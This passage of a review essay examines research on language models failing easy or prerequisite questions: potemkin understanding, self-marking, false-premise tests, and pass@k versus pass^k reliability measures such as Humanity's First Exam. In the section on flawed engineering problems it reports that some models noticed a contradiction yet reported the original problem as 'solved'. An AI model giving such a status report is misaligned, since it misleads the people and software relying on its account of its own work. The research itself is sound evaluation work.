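Micro-PSR is roughly the probability that a model gets a prerequisite right given that it got the dependent question right. If the two answers were unrelated, this would equal the model's ordinary accuracy on the prerequisites. The figures are nearly the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which failed 16.0% of all questions and 15.1% of the prerequisites of questions it had answered correctly. The pupils failed 20.4% of all questions but 6.4% of the prerequisites of questions they had answered correctly.

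On these figures, a right answer from Claude, GPT-4.1 mini or Qwen2.5 32B is almost no help in predicting whether the model will get the prerequisites right. The same was true of Claude 3 Opus on Yang and colleagues' mathematics pairs, in which one question was designed to depend on the other. Qwen3 80B had less room to improve because it failed only 7.5% of questions. Anyone screening a model for gaps in basic mathematics would therefore have to ask the basic questions directly.

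The comparison is rough because it uses overall accuracy in place of accuracy on the prerequisites. Even Claude's small difference overstates what its correct answers predict if the prerequisites are easier than the average question, and understates it if they are harder. Cui and colleagues could settle this by publishing each model's accuracy on the prerequisites alone. They correct their overlap measure for chance but don't correct PSR.

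The share of answers for which Claude got every prerequisite right is even harder to compare with chance. The average question has about 16 prerequisites. If Claude had an independent 84% chance of getting each one right, it would get all 16 right about 6% of the time (0.84¹⁶ ≈ 0.06). The actual share was 31%, which looks like strong evidence of structure.

But 16 is an average, and questions with few prerequisites contribute far more perfect scores than questions with many. Suppose 40% of the questions have one prerequisite and 60% have 26, which also averages 16. Chance alone would then give a perfect score on 34% of them:

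0.4 × 0.84 + 0.6 × 0.84²⁶ ≈ 0.34

We can't tell whether 31% is above or below chance without knowing how the prerequisites are spread across questions. The average number of prerequisites helps little, as Cui and colleagues' own check shows. They expected more perfect scores on a smaller set of questions that averaged only 7.69 prerequisites. The share of perfect scores rose for the pupils and the best model but fell for six of the eight models, including Claude, whose share went from 31.1% to 28.1%. Cui and colleagues nevertheless report that both pupils and models had more perfect scores.

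### Are the pupils really more consistent?

Qwen3 80B and the pupils had almost the same micro-PSR, 0.939 and 0.936. The large gap in their perfect scores must therefore come from how their mistakes are distributed or how many prerequisites count for each answer.

The second possibility is serious because the pupils tried only a small part of the material. The average pupil answered about 307 times, enough to cover at most 4% of the full dataset's 7,652 questions. Cui and colleagues do not say how they treated questions that a pupil never tried. They can't have counted all of these as wrong, since the pupils' PSR would then have been far lower. If they left them out, the pupils had fewer chances to fail. Someone who gets each prerequisite right 93.6% of the time will get five out of five right 72% of the time, but 16 out of 16 only 35% of the time.

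There is a sign that they may instead have pooled the pupils' answers, as they did for the overlap measure. Fewer than 0.01% of the pupils' correct answers had a PSR below 0.2. If individual pupils had often tried only one prerequisite, about 6% of those cases should have scored zero. Pooling would explain the missing zeros, because a majority of pupils can get a question right even when many individuals miss it. It would also undermine the comparison with the pupils' accuracy of 0.796, since the share of questions that most pupils get right can be much higher than the average pupil's score. The 14-point difference in the table could then be partly or entirely a product of the method. (The pupils' published PSR shares also add up to 100.7%, so at least one of them is slightly wrong.)

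If Cui and colleagues did use individual answers, differences in ability would raise the human figure, because strong pupils give more of the right answers and also do better on prerequisites, even if the questions are unrelated. The effect on micro-PSR is probably small. The weak, average and strong groups, each 30% of the pupils, had accuracies of 0.64, 0.80 and 0.89, which implies about 0.97 for the remaining top tenth. If no question depended on another, this mix of pupils would raise micro-PSR from 0.796 to about 0.81. But it would raise the share of perfect scores on 16 prerequisites from about 3% to 14%, so the measure that Cui and colleagues emphasise is much more sensitive to the mix of pupils.

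Teachers also normally introduce a topic after its prerequisites, and almost all the pupils' records span more than a year of lessons and homework. Pupils may therefore have seen many of the dependent questions only once they were ready for them, whereas the models had to answer every question.

### Wrong labels and damaged questions

Cui and colleagues tested one source of error by checking 400 concept labels by hand, and found 317 correct (79.3%). Wrong labels create false prerequisites. For example, one question asks how many trees fit along a 24-metre road if they stand 4 metres apart with none at either end. GPT-4.1 mini labelled the concept as measuring length with equal units, but the hard part is remembering that six gaps need only five trees. If length comes before perimeter in the standards, a model that can work out a perimeter but answers six here will seem to lack a prerequisite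 for it.

The gap between the pupils (81.6%) and the best model (55.7%) stayed about the same on the questions with verified labels, so labelling errors probably don't explain it. The check is limited because, even with correct labels, a prerequisite question can be harder than the one that depends on it.

Damaged questions could have affected the models but not the pupils, who read the originals in Chinese. Seo, Ryu and colleagues (2026) prepared the English version for *Behavior-Aware Item Modeling via Dynamic Procedural Solution Representations for Knowledge Tracing*. They used GPT-5-nano to translate it, then corrected entries in which image file names had ended up among the answer options. Another team translated the same dataset for *Automated Knowledge Concept Annotation and Question Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2024) and found that the blanks had disappeared from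 the fill-in-the-blank questions. Seo and colleagues' version may or may not have the same problem.

Claude's score of only 84% on questions for eight- and nine-year-olds is also suspicious. The research group Epoch AI reports that the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores 86% on mock papers for the AIME, a difficult American competition for secondary-school students. Some of Claude's errors may come from unclear wording, or from software that rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. These errors would look like random failures on prerequisites and would pull Claude's micro-PSR towards its accuracy.

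Damaged questions could account for at most about half of Claude's errors. Qwen3 80B got 92.5% right, so no more than 7.5% of the questions can have been impossible for every model. When Seo and colleagues gave a different Qwen model the questions with their reference solutions, they found faults in only 1.3% of 1,000 outputs, though the solutions would have helped the model get past unclear wording. Marking errors specific to Claude could account for more of its errors. Cui and colleagues don't address the effects of damaged questions, marking errors, untried questions or differences between pupils.

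The evidence that models are less consistent than children is therefore weaker than it appears from the headline figures. There is better support for the finding that a strong model's correct answers are a poor guide to whether it gets the prerequisite questions right. That finding doesn't depend on the children's results, and it agrees with what Yang and colleagues found on a different set of questions.

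### Easy questions and reasoning models

Researchers have also studied more broadly whether models fail on questions that people find easy, including ones that no other question depends on. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting text. They estimated how hard people expected each question to be and compared these estimates with the models' results.

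On average, the models did worse on questions that people find harder, but they made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty. The main exception was GPT-4, which was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones, even to easy questions, except on simple additions and many of the anagrams.

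These failures show why a user can't assume that a model is reliable on everything easier than its best work. They are not prerequisite violations, since unscrambling a ten-letter word doesn't require first unscrambling a different word of three letters. Zhou and colleagues left out models that use sophisticated reasoning techniques. They later collected examples of similar failures in newer systems, including OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, but these examples can't show how common the failures are.

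Later results on reasoning models are mixed. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that training for reasoning helped most on hard questions and sometimes lowered scores on easy ones. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports 85.71% accuracy on logic problems that only 18% of people solve, and 0% on others that 31% of people solve. The model's advantage on the first group is statistically clear, but the paper's own test gives a *p*-value of 1.0 for the second, so the data can't distinguish the model's result from the human one.

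Newer models still fail some questions that most people would find trivial. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions about trips that require bringing an object, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Models averaged 40% on these questions. The paper attributes the mistake to a failure to use knowledge the models have, that a car has to be at the car wash, when the question resembles others where walking is the right answer.

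The order of difficulty looks more normal in engineering, where all eleven models in *EngTrace* (2025), including Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored lower on advanced problems than on easy ones. The differences ranged from 0.6 to 18.1 percentage points, and most were too small to rule out chance. Each extra step in a solution raised the odds of a wrong answer by about a fifth. None of these studies tests a reasoning model on both a question and its prerequisites, so they don't show whether reasoning makes a correct answer better evidence that the model knows the prerequisites.

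## Explaining, using and questioning a basic concept

A recurring weakness of tests that pair an easier question with a harder one is that the easier question may require a skill the harder one doesn't. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by using different tasks to test the same concept. They ask the model to define the concept and then give an example, or they include a mistake about the concept in a question and see whether the model points it out.

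### Defining a concept and then using it

Mancoridis and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind in 2025. They were looking for a failure they call a *potemkin*, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. They chose 12 literary techniques (such as the haiku), 9 ideas from game theory (such as Nash equilibrium) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined all 32 concepts, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways.

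| Task | What the model had to do | Answers collected | Potemkin rate | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether an example fits the concept | 2,030 | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generate | Produce an example that meets extra conditions | 224 | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Change an example so that it fits, or stops fitting | 791 | 0.40 | 40% |

The *potemkin rate* is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong, counting only concepts it has defined correctly. For classification, Mancoridis and colleagues double this share so that pure guessing scores 1. The doubled figure can be read as the share of questions the model guessed on. If a model knows the answers to 45% of yes-or-no questions and guesses on the other 55%, it will get half of its guesses wrong, which is 27.5% of all the questions and doubles to 55%. The rates for generating and editing are not doubled, so classification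 looks like the hardest task for the models, even though they made fewer mistakes on it than on the other two.

GPT-4o's failed ABAB poem shows how a potemkin differs from ordinary ignorance. The model could state the rule and could tell afterwards that its words did not rhyme, but it didn't use this knowledge while writing. With only one attempt, we can't tell whether GPT-4o would usually fail at this or made a one-off mistake.

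Mancoridis and colleagues present a selection of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make. Some of those errors are striking, but they don't show how often people who can define these concepts would make the same mistakes, and parts of the test look hard for anyone.

Averaged across the seven models, the error rate for generating examples was about 71% in game theory, 40% in literature and 16% in psychology. One game theory prompt asks for a three-by-three table of payoffs with a set number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. A person who understands the concept could easily make a mistake here, because the task requires comparing nine pairs of numbers with one another. Another prompt asks for a symmetric game and can add the condition that every payoff in the table, for both players combined,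 must be different. Taken literally, this is impossible, because two players who choose the same action in a symmetric game get the same payoff. Of the 791 editing answers, 630 were also in game theory, so the overall editing rate mostly measures how well models alter payoff tables.

For the psychology questions, models read posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and decided whether the writer showed a particular bias. Three psychologists judged each post and the majority view counted as correct, so a model could be marked wrong even when it agreed with one of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it generated or edited examples of biases, but it disagreed with the majority on 31% of the classifications. Some of these disagreements may reflect debatable posts more than a poor grasp of the biases.

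A definition is also weak evidence of understanding in people, since physics students could recite Newton's third law without believing what it implies. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate this objection. In a simulation, they required several correct classifications as well as a correct definition before checking whether the model could answer ten more questions about the concept. The stricter requirement produced only modest gains.

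The ten-question standard is demanding, since a model that is right 93% of the time would get all ten right only about half the time (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48). The small gains are more informative. A few right answers about a concept predicted the next ones poorly, much as right answers to hard mathematics questions poorly predicted right answers on the prerequisites. If models either understood a concept or didn't, a few correct uses would identify the concepts they understood, and their later answers about those concepts would be much more accurate.

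### Models that mark their own answers

A model that defines a concept correctly but misuses it might have a consistent misunderstanding, like a student who always writes haiku with eight syllables in the middle line. Or it might treat the concept differently from one query to the next. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked each model, in a separate query, whether its own text was an example. A model with a consistent misunderstanding would classify its examples as examples and its non-examples as non-examples.

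On average, 11% of the verdicts contradicted what the model had set out to write. The figure was 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. So GPT-4o's mistakes can't all come from one consistent misunderstanding of each concept.

The same idea led to a second way of measuring potemkins, which needs no human marking:

1. The model answers a question from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and goes on only if it is right.
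2. It writes five new questions about the same concept and answers them.
3. It rewrites its answers to include a subtle mistake.
4. In separate queries, it marks answers of both kinds as correct or incorrect.

Every unexpected verdict counts as a potemkin. The average potemkin rate was 0.62 after doubling, so about 31% of the verdicts were unexpected. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate (0.36) and Gemini 2.0 Flash the highest (0.86).

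Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the true rate. They argue that if a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the marking was wrong, and both are failures to understand the concept. If the model gives a wrong answer and then accepts it, the failure isn't counted, so the true rate can only be higher.

In one of their examples, Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, answered that they were third cousins, and rejected that answer when marking it. The answer was right, because brothers' children are first cousins, their grandchildren are second cousins and their great-grandchildren are third cousins.

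The argument for a lower bound works only if every unexpected verdict comes from misunderstanding the concept. The marking instructions required completely correct reasoning as well as a correct answer, so a model could reject a right answer because of a clumsy explanation. A "subtle mistake" might also not be a mistake, and correctly accepting the answer would then count as a failure. o3-mini almost never disagreed with itself about its own examples, but 33% of its verdicts in the second procedure were unexpected, which suggests that such problems matter. The two tests cover different concepts, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the second test probably measures difficulty with marking as well as with concepts, so 0.62 is not a safe minimum for difficulty with concepts alone.

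Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025) had described a similar loop in *Explain-Query-Test*, published that January. They took 20 concepts from each of the 14 subject areas in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each of five models explained a concept, wrote multiple-choice questions based only on its explanation, and then answered them without seeing the explanation. They report a significant gap between how well the models explained concepts and how well they answered the questions, but give no single figure for its size.

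The gap is hard to interpret because the model also writes the answer key. An answer marked wrong may be correct if the key is faulty, and Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro acknowledge that flaws in the explanation, the questions or the answers can all lower the score. It is also hard to get a question entirely right. Their sample question on graph theory has ten options, five of them correct. GPT-4o picked exactly those five, but a model that judges each option correctly 95% of the time would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro suggest that the method could rank models without an outside test, because its scores correlate with scores on MMLU-Pro. The correlation is only 0.36, which accounts for about 13% of the variation.

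Both designs follow *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), which proposed that models learn to produce expert-like work without first learning to understand it, while people nearly always need the understanding first. The study compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with crowd workers on 13 sets of language tasks. For each task, the models had to write an answer and, separately, pick the right answer from several candidates. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one of the models was better than people at writing answers but worse at picking them. When choosing a summary of a news article, GPT-4 was right every time if the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong.

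Picking the right summary isn't necessarily more basic than writing one. A writer needs only one acceptable summary, while someone picking the right one has to find the flaw in each of the others, which are nearly right. The results are good evidence that the order of difficulty differed between those models and people, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 lacked something it needed to write its own summaries. The study also tested models with questions about text they had written, and people answered the same questions more accurately. It assumed, without testing, that people would do even better on their own writing.

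### Newer models and rules they have written down

No one appears to have published a repeat of the potemkin experiments on models released in 2026. All seven models in the main test date from early 2025 or earlier, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to current systems.

The nearest substitute is *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026), which tested whether Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could use rules they had worked out themselves. In one invented world, force determines an object's speed instead of its acceleration, so a pushed block moves at full speed at once and stops when the push ends. The models read 12 everyday descriptions of this world, inferred its rules, restated them in a usable form, made predictions and reviewed their own work. Each stage ran in a new session that contained only what the model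 had written earlier.

The predictions passed in 14 of 15 trials, and none of the 45 numerical predictions combined the right direction with a ratio taken from ordinary physics. This suggests that newer models can reliably apply an unfamiliar rule when it is simple and stated in the prompt.

The rules and the predictions were less closely connected than this suggests. The judges were two language models, with people reviewing cases where they disagreed too often. In five trials, they found fault with the rules that the model was supposed to predict from, but the predictions still passed in four of them. Either the judges were stricter about the rules than the predictions required, or the models weren't relying on the rules they had written.

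The failure that Zhang had expected in the first world appeared in a harder one, where every measurable quantity loses 1% of its value each second. The models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often calculated its size from ordinary physics, which can give the wrong answer. For example, in ordinary physics the height a pendulum reaches depends on the square of its top speed, so if the speed drops by 1%, the height drops by about 2%. Under the invented rule, both drop by 1%. None of the 15 trials in this world passed every stage. Self-review helped little in any of the worlds, because the model reported no error in at least two-thirds of the trials that contained one.

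The samples are small, with five trials per model in each world. The task also differs from the potemkin tests because the invented rules conflict with physics that the models learned thoroughly in training, while nothing similar conflicts with the rule for a haiku.

### Questions that contain a mistake

Someone who asks about a concept may already misunderstand it, and a model can notice this only by applying what it knows without being asked to. *Quantum-Audit* (Afane, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 350 questions on quantum computing that each contain a false premise. One question assumes that Shor's algorithm gives an exponential speedup on all NP-complete problems, a large class of hard problems, and asks which optimisation technique works best in practice. Shor's algorithm factors numbers and solves one related problem, so the right response is to reject the premise.

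The nine models tested did so between 56.3% and 65.7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 did best. It also scored 84% on the benchmark's 2,000 multiple-choice questions, above the average for human experts. That average is 74.6% in the main text and 79.4% in the appendix, and it comes from a survey of only 30 questions. On the half of the multiple-choice questions that experts wrote, Claude scored 78.4%, which is above the first figure for the expert average but below the second.

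There is no human score for the false-premise questions, and not all of them concern basics. The premise of one is that a technique called dynamical decoupling is the main defence against "QubitHammer" attacks, a subject of recent research. The premise of another is that a method of shaping control pulses "completely eliminates" certain errors, when it only reduces them. A specialist might overlook the exaggeration and answer the question that was probably meant.

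Afane and colleagues could also have compared each model's answer to the QubitHammer question with its answer to another question in their benchmark, about what makes dynamical decoupling ineffective against these attacks. A model that answers the second question correctly but accepts the false premise in the first has the relevant knowledge and fails to use it, while a model that fails both may lack that knowledge. The published scores can't distinguish these cases because they are separate averages.

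In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems, each in a valid version and a version made impossible by changing a single value or assumption. The models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt gave no warning that a problem might be flawed.

One problem involves a beam on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. Under the given loads, the left end lifts by 3.49 mm. In the flawed version, a gauge at that end shows it 2.84 mm lower instead. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and reported that it could not solve the problem. Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but then ignored the gauge, calculated the lift and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down, and Claude Haiku 4.5 based its whole answer on it.

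Three models rejected all 30 flawed problems, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7, Sonnet 5 rejected 3 and Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Skill at solving valid problems didn't fully explain the differences. GPT-5.5 solved fewer problems than Opus 4.8 on a separate set of 25 valid ones (16 versus 19), but it rejected four times as many flawed problems (28 versus 7).

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 flawed problems out of 90, although they stated the flaw before giving a status in all 12 replies. In 11 of them, they answered a corrected version of the problem and still reported the original as solved. An engineer who read the whole reply would see the warning, but software that read only the status would miss it. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in only 8 of its 23 failures, and in 5 of those it still gave numbers for a situation that can't exist, such as a beam carrying more than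 its collapse load.

In a later round, Yang and Wang changed the form the models had to fill in. They replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, but still didn't tell the models to check for defects.

| | Flawed problems rejected, "cannot solve" offered | Flawed problems rejected, "flawed" offered | Valid problems solved, "cannot solve" offered | Valid problems solved, "flawed" offered |
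|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 | 30 | 28 | 30 |
| Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 | 30 | 24 | 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 | 30 | 29 | 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 | 15 | 11 | 7 |

With the new form, the models caught almost every flaw. They evidently had the knowledge to find the contradictions, but whether they acted on it depended heavily on the options they had for reporting a flaw. Three of the four models also solved fewer valid problems with the new form. The scores vary between runs, too. Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in earlier runs with the original form, compared with 12 here.

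This design pairs each flawed problem with a valid version, so it comes closest to connecting a basic failure with an expert answer. But the valid version contains no contradiction, so a model can solve it correctly even if it would not have objected to the false gauge reading in the flawed version. Similarly, a model that defines Pareto optimality and then fails to construct an example might still give sound advice on an auction. The experiments show that models sometimes state knowledge and then fail to apply it. To learn whether a particular expert answer depended on that knowledge, researchers would have to alter or remove the knowledge and see whether the answer changed.

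## Asking elementary questions again and again

Opus 5's score on Yang and Wang's flawed engineering problems varied widely between runs, although its knowledge of mechanics presumably hadn't changed. A single run can't show whether a model lacks the knowledge or has it but doesn't always use it, so some researchers ask each question several times.

They summarise the results with two measures. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* attempts are right. If a model has the same probability *p* of being right on every attempt, and the attempts are independent:

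pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

A model that is right 97% of the time will get all four of four attempts right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885). It will get all four wrong less than once in a million times, so its pass@4 looks perfect. But anyone who needs four right answers in a row will get at least one wrong answer about one time in nine.

Mark Chen and colleagues used pass@k in 2021 to evaluate models trained on code, where a programmer can test several candidate programs and keep one that works. Shunyu Yao and colleagues used pass^k in 2024 for AI agents that deal with customers, who usually get only one answer. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) bases the choice between the two measures on whether someone will catch the mistakes. One success in several tries is enough if failures are easy to detect and retry, but every attempt has to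 succeed if failures may go unnoticed or the output feeds straight into another program.

### Why attempts are not independent

The formulas assume that a model is equally likely to get any question wrong. In practice it is more likely to miss some questions than others, and this changes both measures. Each of the three invented models below gets 97% of a long exam right on a single attempt.

| How the model's mistakes are spread | One attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 |
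|---|---|---|---|
| Right 97% of the time on every question | 97% | Almost 100% | 88.5% |
| Always right on 94% of questions, right half the time on 6% | 97% | 99.6% | 94.4% |
| Always right on 97% of questions, always wrong on 3% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

For the model in the middle row, a mistake on the first attempt raises the chance of a mistake on the second from 3% to 50%, because a mistake means the question is one of the difficult ones. The lowest pass^4 that a model with this average can have is 0.97^4. The more its mistakes cluster on the same questions, the closer pass^4 comes to the ordinary score.

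These models would score the same on an ordinary benchmark, but they need different remedies. The last one seems to lack an ability, and asking it again will never help. The other two can answer every question but sometimes don't. The gap between pass@4 and pass^4 therefore roughly measures unreliability, and the gap between pass@4 and 100% roughly measures missing ability. These measures are rough partly because of luck, since blind guessing on a question with four options gives at least one right answer in four attempts 68% of the time.

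People's repeated answers aren't independent either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) asked people the same everyday reasoning questions twice, and their accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60. A wrong answer the first time made a wrong answer the second time 3.84 times as likely, after allowing for differences between people and between questions.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, the largest test of this kind, on 24 November 2026. It has 544 prompts, 316 with images and 228 with text alone, and none requires specialist knowledge. One task is to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign shown in an image.

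Kelly and colleagues began with elementary mistakes that people had shared widely on X and Reddit after new models came out. From these and other sources they built a pilot set of 500 prompts. Many of these prompts mixed several skills, so the team used them to list 23 single skills and wrote new "seed" questions for each.

Each seed had to test only one skill, and at least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Reviewers also had to judge that the question was easy to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a failure would look absurd in such a capable model.

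The process yielded 321 seeds. The finished exam has 136 families covering 20 of the skills, and each family contains one seed and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that at least three out of four people answered each of the final seeds correctly.

A model passes a family under *Family pass^4* only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. To pass under *Family pass@4*, it only has to solve the family at least once. Kelly and colleagues call the difference the Family Reliability Gap. The models answered each prompt six times, without web search, code or standing instructions from a developer.

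The top five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on one attempt, and they solved every family at least once. On average, they were right throughout 85.8% of families, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 was right throughout 73.7% of families, and the weakest model 18.6%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share answered correctly throughout ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

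GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2% of individual answers wrong. Its 92.4% score is the share of question families it passed, and passing a family takes 16 right answers. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, therefore overstates the error rate by writing that roughly one in thirteen easy questions trips up even the best model. Still, 2.2% is a striking error rate for such simple questions, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's predecessor scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems.

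### An ability that works most of the time

If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). It did so in 92.4%, so its mistakes must cluster in a small number of families. Even in those, it was usually right. If all its wrong answers fell in the 7.6% of families it failed, they would make up about 29% of its answers there (2.2 / 7.6 ≈ 0.29).

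This pattern fits a model that has an ability but uses it unreliably better than a model that lacks the ability. A model that couldn't count objects, or didn't know what "third letter" means, would fail the whole family of questions on nearly every attempt. None of the top five models failed any family that consistently.

The averages are consistent with two explanations, though. The model may miss each of the four prompts occasionally, or it may always miss one and always get the other three right. The model's solving every family at least once rules out the second explanation only if "solving" a family requires a correct answer to each of its four prompts. Under both explanations the model has the general skill, because the prompts share the same logic, but the two problems call for different remedies.

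Supplying a fact, in training or in the prompt, would do little for a model that already has it. If the model's answers vary, a user can ask several times and take the most common one. A model that is right on 70% of independent attempts at a question will be right on at least three out of five attempts 84% of the time. Asking repeatedly doesn't help if the model always misreads the prompt, because all five answers will be wrong. The user will probably also trust five matching answers more than a single one.

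Many of the exam's failures may be of this stubborn kind, because most involve images. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the two largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Since prompts with images make up 58% of the exam, wrong answers must have been roughly twice as common on them as on text-only prompts.

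Kelly and colleagues also checked whether models did better with more reasoning before they answered. Extra reasoning helped far less on visual tasks than on text and symbolic ones, probably because a model can use the extra steps to recheck a sum or a rule, but those steps start from whatever it took in from the picture. If it has counted three mugs without steam when there are four, reasoning further from that count won't correct it.

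### What the exam samples

The exam includes only seeds that at least one model had already failed, so it concentrates on known weak spots. Its scores don't measure how often a model will fail on an ordinary easy question, and they probably make the models look less dependable than they are in everyday use. This effect should be smaller for the newest models, because the five models used to screen the seeds in May and June 2026 were older. Screening also affected the mix of skills tested. Visual errors make up a large share of the total partly because 79 of the 136 families include images.

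Requiring that a failure look absurd also biases the choice of questions, since the most embarrassing mistakes aren't necessarily the most harmful. Few of the questions are prerequisites for any expert task. A radiologist or an engineer never needs to name the colour of the third letter on a neon sign. Much professional work depends on general arithmetic, but only three families of questions cover it. Judging position and direction in an image is closer to what a radiologist does, but success or failure with everyday pictures is weak evidence of how a model would do with scans. The exam doesn't pair its questions with expert ones, so its results can't show a prerequisite violation.

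The people who checked the seeds averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the top five models' scores on the whole exam. Nobody can infer from this how many people would get 16 answers right in a row. Some of their mistakes were presumably slips, and a person asked to count mugs 16 times might well make one.

With 136 families, a score near 92% has a margin of error of about 4 or 5 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Six answers to a prompt will also usually miss a fault that appears once in a hundred attempts. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private to stop developers from training on them, so outsiders can inspect only the other 112. Because the models worked without tools, the results may not carry over to products whose models can use them, for example by writing a short program to count letters.

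### Rewording standard questions

A model may fail one of the exam's variants because the new picture is harder to read than the original. Faghih and colleagues removed most of this uncertainty in October 2026 by changing only the wording of questions from six existing benchmarks. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" are two wordings of one underlying question. They define the *accessibility* of a question *q*, written *A*, as the probability that a model answers it correctly when someone picks one of its equivalent wordings at random. Averaging over questions gives close relatives of pass@k and pass^k:

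Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − *A*)ᵏ

Reliable@k = average of *A*ᵏ

GPT-4.1 mini wrote the new wordings, and two other models removed any that changed the meaning. People who checked a sample of 1,072 pairs agreed with these decisions 97% to 98% of the time. Each question had at least five wordings. Between 18 and 21 models answered each benchmark, without extended reasoning.

A model's *accessibility profile* shows how the values of *A* are spread across a benchmark. Faghih and colleagues call a question *reliable* if the model answers every wording correctly, *absent* if it answers none correctly, and *brittle* if it answers only some correctly. For the median model, 55% of questions were brittle on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 37% on MMLU. The share was 20% to 24% on grade-school word problems, harder mathematics and the use of software tools. Testing more wordings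 could raise these shares but not lower them, because a reliable or absent question can become brittle but a brittle one stays brittle. Most of the models were small or several generations old, so the figures shouldn't be applied to GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2.

A smaller experiment compared rewording questions with repeating them. Four models answered about 400 questions in seven wordings, five times per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to the same question were more often split between right and wrong when the wording changed than when it stayed the same, and the difference was statistically significant. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, 17.2% of pairs were split when the wording changed, compared with 6.6% when it stayed the same.

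Wording is therefore another reason why repeated attempts aren't independent, since they all share a phrasing that may help or confuse the model. Using a different wording for each of five attempts raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points. A test that repeats one prompt will tend to overstate how reliable a model is for users who word the question differently.

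Models with nearly the same average can differ greatly in how many questions they can answer and how consistently they answer them. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had average accessibilities within 0.1 percentage points of each other. But Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points more likely to get all five wordings of a question right, and 9.3 points less likely to get at least one right.

Faghih and colleagues emphasise that such reversals occurred in about half of the 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages. That is not very surprising, because for two attempts, Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the average. If two models have exactly the same average, a model that leads on one measure must trail by the same amount on the other. The better evidence is the 8 pairs in which each model led on one measure by a statistically clear margin of more than 2 points.

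Reasoning had mixed effects, as it did in Google DeepMind's exam. On grade-school word problems, switching on reasoning in six sizes of Qwen3 raised the share of reliable questions more than it raised accuracy. On MMLU, it reduced average accuracy by 3.0 percentage points and the share of reliable questions by 10.9. With reasoning on, Qwen3 8B's accuracy on MMLU's original wordings rose by 6.2 points, but the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording fell by 4.4.

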